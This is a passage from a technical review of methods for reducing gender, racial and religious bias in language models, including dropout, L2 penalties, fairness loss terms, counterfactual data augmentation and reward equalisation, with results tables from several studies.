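The third difference is that a large network can memorise its training cases. The one-weight model can't tell the 415 cases apart, so 0.677 is the best it can do. A large network can use the rest of each comment and may learn to predict every training case correctly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the weights of such a network grow without limit if the penalty is extremely weak. A stronger penalty stops this growth. In a real network, much of an L2 penalty's effect may therefore be to limit the large weights needed to memorise individual comments.

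### Where dropout acts

BERT and similar models have two kinds of dropout. Hidden-activation dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the words' internal vectors to zero. Attention dropout does the same to attention weights, which determine how much information each word's vector takes from other words in each layer. In "The nurse said that ___ was tired", attention dropout might set the blank's attention weight for "nurse" to zero for one training step. Both dropout rates are 0.10 by default in BERT.

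Webster and colleagues expected such interruptions to weaken gendered correlations. This is plausible, but interruption alone is a weak reason to expect less bias. The smaller version of BERT has 12 sets of attention weights in each of its 12 layers. At a dropout rate of 0.15, the chance of cutting the same link in all 12 sets of a single layer is about one in eight billion, so information about the nurse will almost always reach the blank by some route. Dropout also cuts useful links as often as stereotyped ones.

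### What theory predicts for a simple stereotype

In the one-weight model, the effect of dropout can be calculated exactly. Treat $\theta$ as multiplying an input that always equals 1, and let $\delta$ be the dropout rate. When dropout removes the input, the model predicts 50% whatever the value of $\theta$, so the step has no effect on $\theta$. Otherwise, the software multiplies the input by $1/(1-\delta)$ to keep its average unchanged, and the loss is lowest when $\theta/(1-\delta) = 0.74$. Training therefore settles at

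$$\theta = 0.74\,(1 - \delta).$$

With dropout switched off after training, the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.661 if the dropout rate was 0.1 and 0.592 if it was 0.5. The probability of "are" after "they" is 0.984 at the lower rate and 0.909 at the higher one. Even a very high rate leaves about half the skew, but it harms the grammar less than an L2 penalty that reduces the skew by the same amount.

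Unlike the L2 result, this one doesn't depend on how often the association occurs. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the general version for simple models such as logistic regression. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if comment $i$ contains word $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $\beta_j$ be the word's weight, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the comment is toxic. Dropping words at random is then roughly equivalent to adding the penalty

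$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,\beta_j^2.$$

Dropout's effect resembles an L2 penalty, except that a word's weight adds to the penalty only in comments containing the word. The weight also adds very little where the model is confident, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero when $p_i$, the predicted probability for comment $i$, is near 0 or 1. A rare word can therefore keep a large weight if it helps the model make confident predictions.

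Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones. On examples with active informative inputs, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. Dropout's better use of rare, informative inputs helps in most classification tasks, but it is unwelcome if the input is the name of a minority that appears mostly in abusive comments. Dropout would tend to preserve the learned association between that name and abuse, whereas an L2 penalty would shrink it. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (Kimura and Hino, 2022) later reached a similar account of dropout using different mathematics.

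A second theory concerns interactions, which are effects that depend on several inputs together. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proved that, in the simplest case, dropping inputs at rate $p$ multiplies an effect involving $k$ inputs by $(1-p)^k$. At a rate of 0.2, an effect of one word keeps 80% of its strength, while an effect that needs four words together keeps 41%.

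Lengerich and colleagues trained small networks on 1,500 examples of pure noise, so anything the networks learned was spurious. Dropout reduced the spurious effects, especially those involving several inputs. Weight decay reduced them only weakly, and above a strength of 0.2 the networks gave the same output for every input. Lengerich and colleagues also point out that more training data can overcome an L2 penalty but not the shrinkage from dropping inputs.

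A stereotype such as "nurse" predicting "she" needs only one input word, so under this theory, it is among the effects that dropout weakens least. Raising dropout could even make a model rely more on stereotypes. In "The nurse thanked the engineer because she had helped", a model can link "she" to the nurse from those two words alone. To work out that the engineer helped, it has to combine several words, and dropout weakens that kind of reasoning more. By the same logic, dropout might weaken a stereotype about a combination of traits, such as young Muslim men, more than one about Muslims in general.

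Neither theory fits BERT exactly. Wager and colleagues studied models without hidden layers, and in a deep network the $k$ in Lengerich's result counts hidden activations, each of which may already combine several words. Still, neither gives much reason to expect dropout to remove a simple, frequent association.

Webster and colleagues found that raising dropout weakened gendered correlations on several tests. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) reports that dropout lowered English BERT's scores on two bias tests, but lowered a Maltese model's scores on only one of them. Some of the improvement may come from a general loss of information. When Webster and colleagues kept most of BERT's layers fixed while fine-tuning it to judge sentence similarity, accuracy fell for the model with raised dropout but not for the one trained with counterfactual data augmentation. They concluded that dropout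 might have removed useful features.

### Evidence from LoRA fine-tuning

Recent studies of LoRA provide little evidence on the effect of dropout itself. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models fine-tuned with a dropout rate of 0.05 to classify members of the European Parliament by gender. For Mistral Large, the F1 score for women fell from 44.9 to 32.1, while the score for men rose from 72.8 to 75.3. The low dropout rate didn't prevent the gap from widening, but without a run at another rate, we can't tell whether it helped.

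*Debias It Yourself* (2026) compares LoRA settings for models trained to mitigate biases. The average bias score of Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 14.27 and 15.00 across different values of the rank and a related scaling factor. The rank limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. Dropout was 0.05 throughout. In *BA-LoRA*, Chang, Chang and Wu (2024) set dropout to zero in a method they call "bias-alleviating", but by bias they mainly meant noise and imbalance from pre-training rather than social stereotypes.

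A low rank is itself a form of regularisation, and the evidence on its effects conflicts. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that models fine-tuned at lower ranks tended to keep more of their original toxicity after fine-tuning meant to reduce it, and were less accurate for under-represented groups. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found no consistent pattern, though in many cases LoRA was equally fair or fairer.

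In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report the surprising result that regularisation can strengthen a learned preference. They instructed a model to love cats and had it write number sequences, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers alone. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 sequences, the second model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With LoRA at rank 1, it did so 87% of the time. Weight penalties had a similar effect. At rank 256 and with 10,000 sequences, a model barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with a tuned L2 penalty it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised model at rank 8, or more strongly. A penalty also strengthened the transfer of a preference for Catholicism through ordinary written answers.

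Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. They chose the learning rates that produced the strongest preference, so the figures show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. A liking for cats is not a social stereotype, but stereotypes are often simple patterns too, so regularisation that discourages memorising could lead a model to rely on them more.

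### Which biases these methods could reduce

Dropout and L2 penalties are most likely to weaken associations that a model memorises from very little data. Suppose 10% of comments are hostile, and 300 different names each occur in four comments. By chance, about one name will have at least three hostile comments out of four. A large model can learn from this that the name signals hostility. An L2 penalty should shrink such a rare association strongly. Dropout should weaken an association with a single name less, but it should have more effect if the model has memorised a particular combination of words.

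A developer who tunes dropout or $\lambda$ for the best predictions on new comments from the same site will tend to choose a setting that preserves a well-supported association, such as the one between "gay" and toxicity in Dixon and colleagues' data. About 640 comments in that data contain the word, so chance would typically shift their toxic share by only about two percentage points. The association therefore probably also helps predict toxicity in new comments from the site.

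A developer can check whether an association is specific to the training sample by repeating the joint counts on fresh comments from the same source. If the association disappears, stronger regularisation is worth trying. If it recurs, the developer will probably need to change the data or use a penalty defined in terms of the groups.

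## Adding a penalty for unequal treatment of groups

A targeted penalty needs the same knowledge of groups as balancing, and often the same list of word pairs. The difference is that the developer leaves the text alone and penalises the model's predictions instead. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{bias}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{bias}}$ measures unequal treatment, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight equal treatment gets. Unlike dropout and L2 penalties, this penalty acts directly only on differences between the named groups.

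### Making paired words equally likely

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, proposed a simple version for pairs such as "she" and "he". At each position in the text, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|\ln\frac{P(f_i)}{P(m_i)}\right|,$$

where $G$ is the number of pairs, and $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the female and male words in pair $i$. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.3, that pair's log ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69. It would also be 0.69 for probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, because only the ratio matters. Lee and Chung tried a penalty of this kind on their Korean comments.

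In the one-weight model of the Korean word counts, the log ratio of "woman" to "man" is $\theta$, so the penalty is $\lambda|\theta|$. An L2 penalty took the same form when $\theta$ was the product of two weights, so this penalty removes the skew at the same $\lambda$, 0.177. But the probability of "are" after "they" now stays at 0.990, because those words aren't on the list. In a real network, predictions share weights, so some side effects are likely.

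The penalty also applies regardless of context. After "My mother said that", a model should give "she" a much higher probability than "he", but the penalty pushes the two probabilities together. Qian and colleagues suggested that a future version penalise only biased uses. They also pointed out that some gendered words, such as "pregnant", have no counterpart of the other gender.

### Whether the benefit extends beyond the chosen words

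The main objection is that a penalty on chosen words may improve a metric built from those words and little else. The study by Qian and colleagues is a good test of this because it measured bias in several ways. They trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on about 8 million tokens of *Daily Mail* articles.

Their measure of occupation bias is the average log ratio of the probabilities of paired words after prompts such as "The doctor is a", which is almost the same quantity as the penalty. Their measure of co-occurrence bias is how unevenly neutral words appear near male and female words in text the model generates. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

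| Training | Occupation bias | Co-occurrence bias | Male words per female word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.447 | 0.531 | 1.42 | 117.8 |
| Penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.459 | 1.46 | 118.7 |
| Penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 1.25 | 120.3 |
| Penalty, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 1.05 | 121.0 |
| CDA | 0.703 | 0.208 | 1.04 | 118.0 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, occupation bias fell by 99% but co-occurrence bias fell by only 14%, and the model still wrote many more male words than female ones. A developer who looked only at occupation bias would have stopped at this value. With $\lambda = 1$, co-occurrence bias fell by 59%, nearly as much as with CDA, though perplexity was higher. The penalty can therefore reduce bias beyond the penalised words, but the developer needs a metric other than occupation bias to choose $\lambda$.

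The evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay for Bias Mitigation*, Haque, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies and tested an existing penalty that used only "he" and "she". Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty lowered a score for gendered words in the model's sentences from 0.860 to 0.790, but raised perplexity from 15.4 to 21.9. It barely changed the score on WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT is based (0.582 and 0.589).

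Haque and colleagues proposed an alternative that adds an attention layer to compare the input with a few reference words, then weakens the strongest links to those words. With only "he" and "she" as references, the two bias scores fell to 0.340 and 0.194, with a perplexity of 22.6. But the researchers chose the settings partly for their WEAT results on this model, and small changes to one setting gave WEAT scores of 0.341 and 0.665. On Llama 3 8B, the WEAT score barely changed and perplexity rose from 19.9 to 47.0.

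### Penalising a gender direction

A penalty on the model's word vectors can reach words that belong to no pair. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, took the differences between the vectors of pairs such as "man" and "woman", and found the main directions in which the pairs differed. Let $B$ contain those directions and $N$ the vectors of words that ought to be neutral. The penalty is

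$$\lambda\,\|NB\|_F^2,$$

which adds up the squared lengths of the neutral words' components along the gender directions. If the vector for "nurse" leans towards the female side, it adds to the loss even though "nurse" is not in any pair.

They trained LSTMs on three collections of text and measured how unevenly words appeared near male and female words in the models' output. One version of the measure counted words up to ten places away. The other had no fixed limit but gave more weight to closer words. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the results were:

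| $\lambda$ | Bias within ten words | Bias with no fixed limit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 118.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 116.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 116.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 121.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 120.6 |

Bias measured within ten words fell until $\lambda$ reached 0.5 and then rose above its original level, which Bordia and Bowman attribute to unstable training. Perplexity also rose. On the other two datasets, the best $\lambda$ was 0.01, so a developer can't assume that a good setting for one dataset will suit another.

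By the second measure, however, bias rose at every weight on the news articles, and also rose on one of the other collections, although Bordia and Bowman write that the two measures showed the same pattern. They put more trust in comparing each word's bias in the output with its bias in the training text. By that comparison, the best setting on the news articles weakened the link between the two. They also warn that the treated models probably contain bias that their measures can't detect. When Qian and colleagues tried this penalty, it reduced co-occurrence bias from 0.531 to 0.381 but raised occupation bias from 1.447 to 1.861.

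The LSTM experiments trained small models from scratch, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large pre-trained model.

### Comparing a text with its swapped copy

Because a classifier outputs a label, with no paired words to equalise, the developer can instead compare its predictions for a comment and for a copy with a different group term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The paper's penalty is the absolute difference between the log-odds of the two predictions. For these sentences the log-odds are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty is about 7.8 before multiplying by $\lambda$.

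CDA would train the classifier on the copy with the original label, whereas this penalty directly penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the copy. Garg and colleagues report that it made predictions more equal without harming classification, although they used a convolutional network rather than a fine-tuned language model. They also kept 12 of the 47 single-word group terms out of training to test the penalty on words it had not covered.

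For generative models, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty on the whole distribution of next words. The developer writes $n$ prompts that differ only in the group term. If $p_i$ is the model's distribution after prompt $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the distributions, the penalty is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$L_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}).$$

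$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so the penalty is zero when all the prompts lead to the same predictions. With this penalty, the developer doesn't have to choose which predicted words to equalise, but still has to list the groups.

### A penalty that needs no word list

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) tried to stop BERT from relying too heavily on any single word. Its method is an untargeted regulariser, but it addresses a weakness of dropout, which in theory weakens the effects of single words least.

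Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of attention that word $i$ gives to word $j$. The entropy of word $i$'s attention is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}.$$

In a ten-word sentence, the entropy of a word's attention is zero if all the attention goes to one word and 2.30 if it is spread evenly. The researchers smooth the attention weights first, which narrows this range. They then average the entropy over the words in each layer, add up the layers, multiply the total by a constant and subtract the result from the loss, so training favours drawing on more of the sentence.

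The comparison method was SOC, a penalty that reduces the importance of listed group terms. The main bias measure was AUC on artificial sentences mentioning a particular group, averaged over the groups. An AUC of 50 is chance. F1 measures classification performance on real tweets.

| Method | AUC, English misogyny | F1, English misogyny | AUC, hate speech against various groups |
|---|---|---|---|
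| BERT | 71.0 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| SOC, full word list | 78.1 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| SOC without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 51.1 | not tested |
| Attention entropy | 80.1 | 70.9 | 74.3 |

Removing two of the 24 listed terms made SOC do worse than untreated BERT. This supports the objection to word lists, although those were the only listed terms in the test sentences. SOC's results also varied more between runs. With the full list, it scored slightly higher than attention entropy on the other two measures of bias for English misogyny (76.6 against 75.2 on both).

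On Italian misogyny detection, Attanasio and colleagues raised AUC only from 47.3 to 48.6, which is still below chance. A classifier that spreads its attention may still use a group term, because the term still receives some of that attention.

### Equalising rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers often train chat models further with reinforcement learning. The chat model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this standard procedure improved answers overall but increased differences between groups.

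The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person was black or white, or female or male. In 1,737 pairs both people should get equivalent answers, in 379 the answers should differ, and in 466 either approach was acceptable. An AI model assigned these labels, following a policy developed with experts. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on pairs that should get equivalent answers.

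The reward model contributed to the problem. When Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both versions of a prompt, the answers received the higher reward under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%. Such a constant difference does not affect training, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored relatively better under the prompt the language model had written them for, even though they contained none of the group terms that the researchers swapped. This rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the group.

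One remedy is to penalise $\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$, where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average rewards for the two versions. The difficulty is that rewards for different prompts may not be on the same scale. Demir and colleagues therefore also compared both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the group terms where necessary:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

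Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are their answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ is the swap. For example, the first term measures whether answers written for men would score as well as those written for women if both were about a woman.

After 1,000 training steps, the standard method had the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. The swapped comparison received the highest ratings for equal treatment in open-ended answers, and general answer quality was similar. With the swapped comparison, answers written for a group scored on average 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than swapped answers written for the other group. This difference was larger with the standard method for all four groups.

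The four remedies tested slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. The ratings are also noisy, because they came from three AI judges that saw one answer at a time and agreed only moderately beyond chance.

Another remedy penalised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between next-word distributions. It did well on tests with fixed choices but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, the researchers asked about the roles of a "male" and a "female change management executive". The average divergence was only 0.007, yet the model described the woman's job as largely about promoting gender inclusion. Small differences at each word can add up over a long answer, so even a penalty on every predicted word can miss a difference in meaning.

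Developers can also correct the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, trained reward models under fairness constraints and proved that the fairness carries over to language models trained with them. They report less bias across several models, with no loss of quality.

### When equal treatment is wrong

Penalising unequal treatment means assuming that the correct answer doesn't depend on the group, but in medicine it sometimes does. A man and a woman who ask which cancer screening they need should get different answers, and making those answers more alike could harm one or both of them.

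In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) also give legal examples, such as the US military draft, which applies only to men. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as bias. A developer who chose $\lambda$ using one of these could unknowingly make the model worse at questions that require a distinction between groups. On their own benchmark, which includes such questions, existing methods of reducing bias sometimes made models perform worse.

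*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may detect a relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Prompting them to identify the differences that matter before deciding improved results on four benchmarks. A penalty applied to every prompt could strengthen the tendency to treat everyone the same.

Toxicity classifiers face a similar problem. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a penalty that made the classifier score both sentences alike might cause it to miss the insult. They therefore tried applying the penalty only to comments labelled as non-toxic, where they expected fewer such cases.

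Demir and colleagues also tried a selective penalty, training on a mixture of prompts and applying the penalty only to pairs that called for equivalent answers. On pairs that called for different answers, the quality of the open-ended answers stayed close to its starting level, whereas it fell under standard training. But with the swapped comparison, the model was less accurate on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment than it was after standard training. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was as large as with no penalty.

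## Experiments that tried both remedies

Most of the experiments described so far tested one remedy at a time, on different models and with different measures, so they can't show whether balancing or regularising works better. A few studies applied both to the same model. Nearly all of these used an extra round of pre-training and measured bias mainly with template tests, so their conditions were quite different from those of a developer fine-tuning a classifier. Lee and Chung came closer to that situation by applying both remedies during fine-tuning, but their results are the hardest to interpret.

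### Korean comments

Lee and Chung fine-tuned KcBERT to predict hidden words in about 40,000 Korean texts from news sites and YouTube. To balance the data, they changed the number of terms for women from 281 to 208 and for men from 134 to 208, but they don't explain how. Turning 73 of the terms for women into terms for men would give almost exactly these counts, but it would also turn some hostile comments about women into hostile comments about men. For race, where the counts were already similar, they replaced harmful words near "black" with harmless ones.

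The training was regularised with a dropout rate of 0.5, five times BERT's usual rate, and an L2 setting of 0.01. The paper also describes the targeted penalty on paired words, but doesn't report its strength or a separate result for it.

| Bias measured | Remedy credited in the results | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Dropout and L2 | 0.1175 | 0.0395 |
| Gender | Balancing | 0.44 | 0.30 |
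| Race | Dropout and L2 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Gender bias fell by about a third with balancing, while with regularisation ethnic bias fell by two thirds and racial bias nearly quadrupled. Fine-tuning itself could have caused these changes, because the chart behind the scores compares KcBERT before fine-tuning with the fine-tuned model. The abstract supports this explanation for ethnic bias, since it reports the fall in the fine-tuned model and then introduces the two remedies as a response to the results. In Ahn and Oh's experiment, fine-tuning a Korean BERT without any remedy also halved its ethnic bias score.

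Lee and Chung give yet another account in their conclusion. They credit the improvement in ethnic bias to both remedies together and write that balancing alone reduced racial bias, but they give no score for race after balancing. The rise from 0.14 to 0.52 isn't good evidence that regularisation causes harm either. They attribute it to the hostile words around "black" in the comments, so the model most likely learned this association and regularisation failed to prevent it. The theory of dropout and L2 penalties predicts this for an association with plenty of support in the data.

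The gender result is more plausible. Terms for men outnumbered terms for women by 5 to 2 in KcBERT's pre-training text, but terms for women were about twice as common as terms for men in the fine-tuning comments. Fine-tuning reversed the model's preference from men to women, so it makes sense that equalising the counts would weaken the new preference. Still, the test used only one template with 55 social positions, and it isn't clear what the score measures. If it is an LPBS, as the methods section implies, a uniform preference for one gender should have cancelled out.

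The losses raise a different problem.

| Training | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| No added regularisation | 1.3068 | 1.7280 |
| Dropout | 1.3137 | 1.7014 |
| L2 | 1.3138 | 1.7015 |
| Dropout and L2 | 1.3136 | 1.7013 |

The three regularised runs differ by at most 0.0002. Dropout at 0.5 would normally raise the training loss considerably, and a small L2 penalty seems unlikely to have the same effect to three decimal places. The dropout setting may never have taken effect, in which case all three runs were almost the same and differed from the first run in some other way.

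The L2 setting may have changed nothing either. Lee and Chung used the AdamW optimizer, and PyTorch's version of AdamW applies a weight decay of 0.01 unless the developer chooses another value. If they used PyTorch's default, the model labelled as having no L2 had the same weight decay as the model with it. Even an increase from 0 to 0.01 would have had little effect, because at their learning rate of 0.00001 the decay would have shrunk each weight by only about 0.1% over ten passes through the data.

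The text also conflicts with the tables, putting the fall in validation loss at about 0.014 when the tabulated figures give 0.027. The abstract reports a decrease in training loss, but training loss rose. The methods section specifies 10 passes through the data, while the results mention 47. All the results come from a single random seed. The study therefore supports, at most, the claim that equalising word counts weakened a gender preference that fine-tuning had introduced.

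### Gendered correlations in BERT and ALBERT

Webster and colleagues ran a much more careful comparison on the large versions of BERT (334 million parameters) and ALBERT (18 million). For dropout, they continued pre-training the public BERT on Wikipedia for 100,000 steps, a tenth of its original training. They tried several rates and report the best, 0.15 for attention weights and 0.20 for hidden activations. ALBERT normally has no dropout, so they introduced it at a rate of 0.05. For CDA, they pre-trained both models from scratch on original and swapped sentences.

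They measured gendered correlations in four ways:

- **Pronouns:** how closely the model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation follows the real share of women in it.
- **Sentence similarity:** whether the model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and how closely such differences follow the share of women in each occupation.
- **Biographies:** how steeply the true-positive-rate gap between men and women changes with the share of women in an occupation.
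- **Predicted words:** how many of the model's top completions for sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" differ significantly between women and men, on average per template. One version uses first names and the other uses gendered nouns such as "the poetess".

Zero is the ideal for each of these measures. The last three rows of the table show how well the models performed the tasks.

| Measure | BERT | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
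|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Predicted words, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Predicted words, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Pronoun performance | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
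| Similarity performance | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Biography accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Both remedies clearly weakened the pronoun and sentence-similarity correlations. On BERT, dropout had the larger effect on pronouns and CDA on sentence similarity. On ALBERT, CDA had the larger effect on both.

The main advantage of an untargeted method is that it can reduce bias that a word list misses, such as bias linked to first names. The CDA word list contained pairs such as "man" and "woman" but no names, and CDA barely reduced the number of gendered completions after names in BERT. Dropout, which needs no word list, cut that number by about four fifths. In ALBERT, however, dropout raised the number from 3.1 to 3.9. This may be due to the lower dropout rate, the model's different design, or chance.

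Dropout also affected the two models' task performance differently. Pronoun performance fell from 0.93 to 0.88 on BERT but by only 0.01 on ALBERT. BERT's sentence similarity score fell from 0.89 to 0.82, which Webster and colleagues don't regard as a significant loss. The lower score had a standard deviation of 0.15 over five fine-tuning runs, so a single failed run may explain the fall. Four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.54 would give roughly these figures. CDA lowered performance by at most 0.01 on any task. But its similarity correlation of 0.06 on BERT had a standard deviation of 0.21, so some runs probably still had a substantial correlation, positive or negative.

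Biographies were the only test of bias on real text, and neither remedy reduced it. The slope stayed the same with dropout and rose slightly with CDA. Webster and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from this result because they found errors in the labels. They also point out that the other measures would be zero for a model with no concept of gender, whereas equal accuracy on biographies may require a model to recognise that people describe men and women differently. The result fits Steed and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning data largely determine bias on this task.

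The comparison somewhat favours dropout, since Webster and colleagues chose its rates by looking for the lowest correlations and don't describe a similar search for CDA. They also compared only one pre-trained model per remedy. Repeating the fine-tuning five times shows how much the results vary between fine-tuning runs, but not how much they would vary between pre-training runs.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared 25 versions of BERT pre-trained entirely on augmented text with versions that received it only in additional training. The average gender correlation was 0.192 for the first group and 0.256 for the second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). The p-value fell to 0.005 when the analysis treated the occupations in the test as the only ones of interest, allowing for variation between models but not between occupations.

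### Over-correction and words outside the list

Webster and colleagues also tried one-sided CDA as extra training for an existing model. This changed the correlations more than two-sided CDA did, but sometimes made them negative, so the model associated occupations with the opposite gender from the one in the original text. They therefore used the two-sided version for their main results. Their experience suggests that developers using one-sided CDA should check the sign of a bias score as well as its size.

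They then tested whether CDA could weaken associations for words missing from its list. Starting from a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, they replaced only first names beginning with A to M. The replacement had the same gender as the original name, the opposite gender, or a random gender. The table gives the average number of gendered completions per template.

| Words tested | Original BERT | Same-gender replacements | Opposite-gender replacements | Random-gender replacements |
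|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from A to M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names from N to Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Random replacement reduced the number for all three sets of words, including the two left out of the list. Webster and colleagues take this as a sign that CDA can weaken a model's associations with gender in general, as well as with individual words. The reduction was much smaller outside the list, at 20% for names from N to Z compared with 69% for names from A to M.

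The same-gender column is a control, because replacing "Anna" with "Maria" leaves the sentence's association with women unchanged. Even so, the number for names from A to M fell from 3.9 to 2.5, so about half of the improvement with random replacements may have come from the extra training or from mixing up the names. Same-gender replacement did not help with the words outside the list, which makes the drops to 2.0 and 0.8 more convincing.

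Opposite-gender replacement did no better than same-gender replacement on names from A to M, which is odd because it should balance the word counts best. If every sentence about a woman has a copy about a man, each context occurs equally often with both genders. If the replacement names are chosen at random, only about half of those copies are about men, so about three quarters of the names across the originals and copies are still female. Either the balance of the data isn't what reduced the bias here, or results vary considerably between runs, and there is no way to tell which with only one model for each kind of replacement.

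### Relearning bias during fine-tuning

Webster and colleagues tracked whether corrections made to BERT before fine-tuning lasted as it was fine-tuned on sentence similarity. The untreated model's gendered correlation rose as it became better at the task. The correlation also tended to rise in the models treated with dropout or CDA, but it remained lower than in the untreated model.

Freezing most of BERT's layers during fine-tuning lowered accuracy with dropout but not with CDA, and the correlation was also weaker with CDA. With dropout, freezing about 16 of the 24 layers was a good compromise, because the correlation fell while accuracy stayed high.

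This resistance to relearning may depend on the task. A model can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing without learning much about gender and occupations. When it predicts occupations from biographies, gendered words help it get the right answer, so fine-tuning favours restoring the association between gender and occupation. That would explain why both remedies still helped after fine-tuning on sentence similarity but not on biographies.

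### Gender, race and religion

Meade and colleagues extended the comparison to racial and religious bias and to a generative model, GPT-2. They trained each model for 2,000 more steps on a tenth of English Wikipedia, either adding swapped sentences or raising the dropout rate. For race and religion, CDA rotated three terms at a time, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". A single dropout model could be used for gender, racial and religious bias.

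The table gives the results for the small versions of BERT and GPT-2. The ideal score is zero on SEAT and 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. GLUE is the average score on nine language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. The perplexity and GLUE figures are for the models treated for gender bias. BERT's perplexity is an approximation suited to masked models.

| Measure | BERT | BERT, CDA | BERT, dropout | GPT-2 | GPT-2, CDA | GPT-2, dropout |
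|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| SEAT, race | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.554 | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| SEAT, religion | 0.492 | 0.339 | 0.377 | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| StereoSet, gender | 60.3 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
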